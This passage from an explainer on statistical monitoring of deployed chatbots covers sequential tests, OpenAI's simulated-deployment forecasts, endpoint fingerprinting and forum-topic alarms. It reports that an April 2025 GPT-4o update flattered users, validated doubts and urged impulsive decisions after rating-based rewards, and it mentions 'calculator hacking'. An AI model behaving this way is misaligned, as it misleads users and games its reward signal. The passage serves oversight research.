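The death of a patient with a 1% risk multiplies the ratio by 1.98, and the death of a patient with a 30% risk by only 1.54. Survival of the high-risk patient multiplies it by 0.77, which counts strongly in the surgeon's favour, while survival of the low-risk patient barely changes it (0.99).

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied this test retrospectively to two British scandals. Harold Shipman was a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients over more than two decades. The test could have raised an alarm about him in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which other patients his were compared with. For children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many infants died between 1984 and 1995, the test could have raised an alarm once national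 figures for 1991 were published. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011) tried the same kind of test on past records of 23,020 heart operations in Massachusetts.

The method would also work for chatbots. A developer could predict an incident probability for each prompt from its topic and use that as the baseline for the reply, so a surge of questions about medication would raise the expected count along with the actual one. The bet stays fair as long as each true probability is no higher than the predicted one. The test is therefore only as reliable as the prediction model, which would have little training data at ten incidents a day.

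### Software releases at Netflix

Netflix's canary tool, Kayenta, compared the old and new versions of a program with tests designed to be checked only once, such as the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of measurements. Netflix had plenty of data, but its engineers checked the results before all of it had arrived, which led the company to invest in sequential tests. To show how repeated checks cause false alarms, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions, with a test at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000. The Mann–Whitney test gave a false alarm in 57 of the 100, another standard test in 64, and the sequential test they proposed in none.

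Their test compares whole distributions. The engineers care about how long a film takes to start, for example, and an update might leave the average unchanged while making the wait much worse for people with slow connections. So for each version, the test tracks the share of waits below every possible length of time and puts a confidence band around it. After n observations, the band extends on each side by

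ε<sub>n</sub> = 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n)

where e is the base of natural logarithms and each version gets half of the total α. The bands hold at all times at once, like a confidence sequence. The alarm goes off when the bands of the two versions separate anywhere. If they never separate, the developer can stop when the bands are narrow enough to rule out any difference worth caring about.

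In the first case study, a change to the app made films start later. The p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the confidence band for the rise in the median wait ran from 11 to 255 milliseconds, so the fault was quite possibly small. In the second, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device. The test compared the gaps between successful starts, which were longer in the new version, and raised an alarm after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old tests would have needed 30 minutes or more in both cases.

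Much of that speed comes from Netflix's traffic. With 100,000 graded outputs from each model and α at 1%, each band would extend nearly one percentage point either way, about a hundred times the baseline rate of incidents. Testing the gaps between incidents works better. If the new model's rate is double the old one's, the two distributions of gaps differ by at most 25 percentage points, and the bands separate after roughly 1,200 incidents. The two-stream test, which bets on which model each incident came from, needs about 81. In the running example, testing the gaps would take about 80 days of grading, and the two-stream test would take five and a half.

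Lindon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method assumes that the pattern of gaps stays fixed during the test, which is reasonable for a test that lasts 11 seconds but not for one that lasts days. For events that accumulate slowly, they suggest testing each version's share of the events, as the two-stream test does.

### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old model that took about 24 hours.

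OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not stop the update. OpenAI had run an A/B test on a small share of users, with measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were positive.

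Better statistics, such as a sequential test on the thumbs-up rate, would not have helped, because that rate was moving in the right direction. A sequential test might even have made things worse by letting OpenAI finish the A/B test sooner and with more confidence. The update had also added users' ratings as a reward signal in training, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had rewarded.

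With the right measure, the rise in sycophancy would have been easy to detect, because sycophancy is far more common than the harms in the running example. If a judge had marked 1% of answers as sycophantic before the update and 2% after it, a bet on a doubling would have needed about 1,200 graded answers, or 17 minutes of grading at the running example's pace. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

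### Forecasts from simulated deployments

By 2026, OpenAI was counting more behaviours. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) presents forecasts made by having each new model answer old conversations, a method that Williams and colleagues describe in their paper. The 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI registered its predictions of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4 before releasing it. The forecasts for earlier models are weaker evidence because OpenAI made them after those models were released.

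The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. When the rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts were more accurate than those based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts or on the assumption that the old rate would continue.

Such a forecast is available on release day and refers to the new model, but it is often too inaccurate to use as the baseline for monitoring. Half of all forecasts are off by more than 1.5-fold, and an error of that size can cause either a false alarm or a missed increase. If the forecast is 10 and the model's normal rate is 15, the bet on a doubling grows and raises a false alarm after about 1.2 million outputs, or 12 days. If the forecast is 15 and an update takes the rate from 10 to 20, the bet loses money on average because it only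 grows at rates above 21.6, and the developer would probably never be alerted to the doubling.

The developer wants to know whether the update made things worse, so the new model should be compared with the old model's actual rate rather than with a forecast. This is true even though OpenAI's forecasts predicted the new model's rate more accurately than the old rate did.

A forecast is safer as a guide to betting. If the simulation suggests that one behaviour will triple, the developer can put more of the stake on that outcome, and a wrong guess only delays detection. The developer can also compare the old and new models by running both on the same prompts in the simulation. OpenAI found that much of its error, especially in the worst cases, came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, such as web searches that return different results the second time. These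 errors may affect both models similarly, and if so, the ratio of their simulated rates would be more accurate than either rate alone. OpenAI checks for such errors by simulating a model that is already in use and comparing the result with its real traffic.

Simulation may be most useful for finding new kinds of misbehavior to count. OpenAI identified only one new kind of misalignment in that period, calculator hacking, and writes that an automated search of the simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. The forecast of its rate for GPT-5.4 was about twenty times too low, but a judge built to detect it can correct the estimate within days of release.

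OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The running example's baseline is twenty times that rate. OpenAI also notes that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. Monitoring after release is also slow when the baseline is 1 in 200,000, because detecting a doubling takes about 2.4 million graded outputs, or 24 days.

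Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rule for deciding when a rise in harmful outputs in live traffic is large enough to act on. The company may still have one, since both accounts were written to explain something else.

### Watching from outside

Outsiders can't see a developer's traffic, but they can approximate it. When OpenAI repeated its simulations with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with its own recent data. An outsider can also send prompts to the service or listen to its users.

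*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* takes the first approach. Its system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests to a model every few hours and turns the first token (a word or part of one) of each reply into a list of numbers. The resulting collection is a fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints X and Y, the system calculates for each prompt the energy distance

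2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

which is twice the average distance between replies from different fingerprints, minus the average distances between replies within each one. It is zero if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The system adds up these distances over all prompts, shuffles the replies between the two fingerprints many times to see how large the total gets by chance, and so obtains a p-value. It then converts the series of p-values into accumulating evidence with e-values. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

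In controlled tests, the system detected a new model family, a new version, a compressed model and a change of serving software at the next fingerprint. A small change in the randomness setting took 18 fingerprints to detect. The published version of *Behavioral Fingerprints* adds that there were no false alarms, although the experiments were short. One weakness is that every comparison uses the same baseline fingerprint. If that fingerprint is unusual, all the later p-values will be too low, much as a single day of logs can distort a baseline rate. The paper doesn't explain how the e-values allow for this.

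Results on live services varied widely among companies selling access to the same open model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The version hosted by Moonshot, which made the model, never set off an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra, did. In December, an alarm about a third host, Parasail, turned out to have been caused by a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

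All of these alarms may have been correct, but none of them was about harm. A system that looks only at first tokens might detect a change in how often a model refuses, but at the baseline rate, 800 requests have less than a one in ten chance of containing an incident. The alarms are useful in practice to a company that builds on somebody else's model. An alarm is a sign that the model may have changed since the company tested it, and that the company should run its safety tests again. The alarms stop being useful for this when a host sets one off every few hours.

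Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, listen to the users. They collected 137,154 posts from r/ChatGPT, a forum on Reddit, written between December 2022 and November 2025. A typical day had about 107. Their method, PuLSE, first learns a set of topics from the posts without being told what to look for. It then runs two kinds of anytime-valid test:

- Whether the current topics still describe new posts well. If not, the method learns new ones. This happened three times in the whole period.
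- Whether a chosen topic has become more common than it was, by more than 5%.

They allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm, split among the monitored topics. The limit on needless relearning comes from a method for running a long series of e-value tests.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy became more common soon after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. PuLSE would have raised an alarm about them as early as 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. Watching more topics at once delayed the alarm by only a few weeks.

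However, Dai and colleagues ran this analysis in retrospect, knowing that therapy would matter. A topic about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at around the same time, and they concede that perhaps nobody would have thought it important. Whether an alarm went off depended more on the wording of the topic than on the statistics. The topics learned in early 2023 described therapy less precisely, and with them no test on the therapy topic ever raised an alarm, even when it was the only topic monitored.

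Forum posts also depend on what people feel like writing about. The people who post are a small and unrepresentative share of ChatGPT's users, and a rise in posts about therapy doesn't show that harmful therapy is rising. Of the posts that discussed therapy but not companionship, a fifth were stories about how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Still, the alarm could have given OpenAI a reason in the autumn of 2024 to have a judge start grading emotional conversations, half a year before it needed the results.
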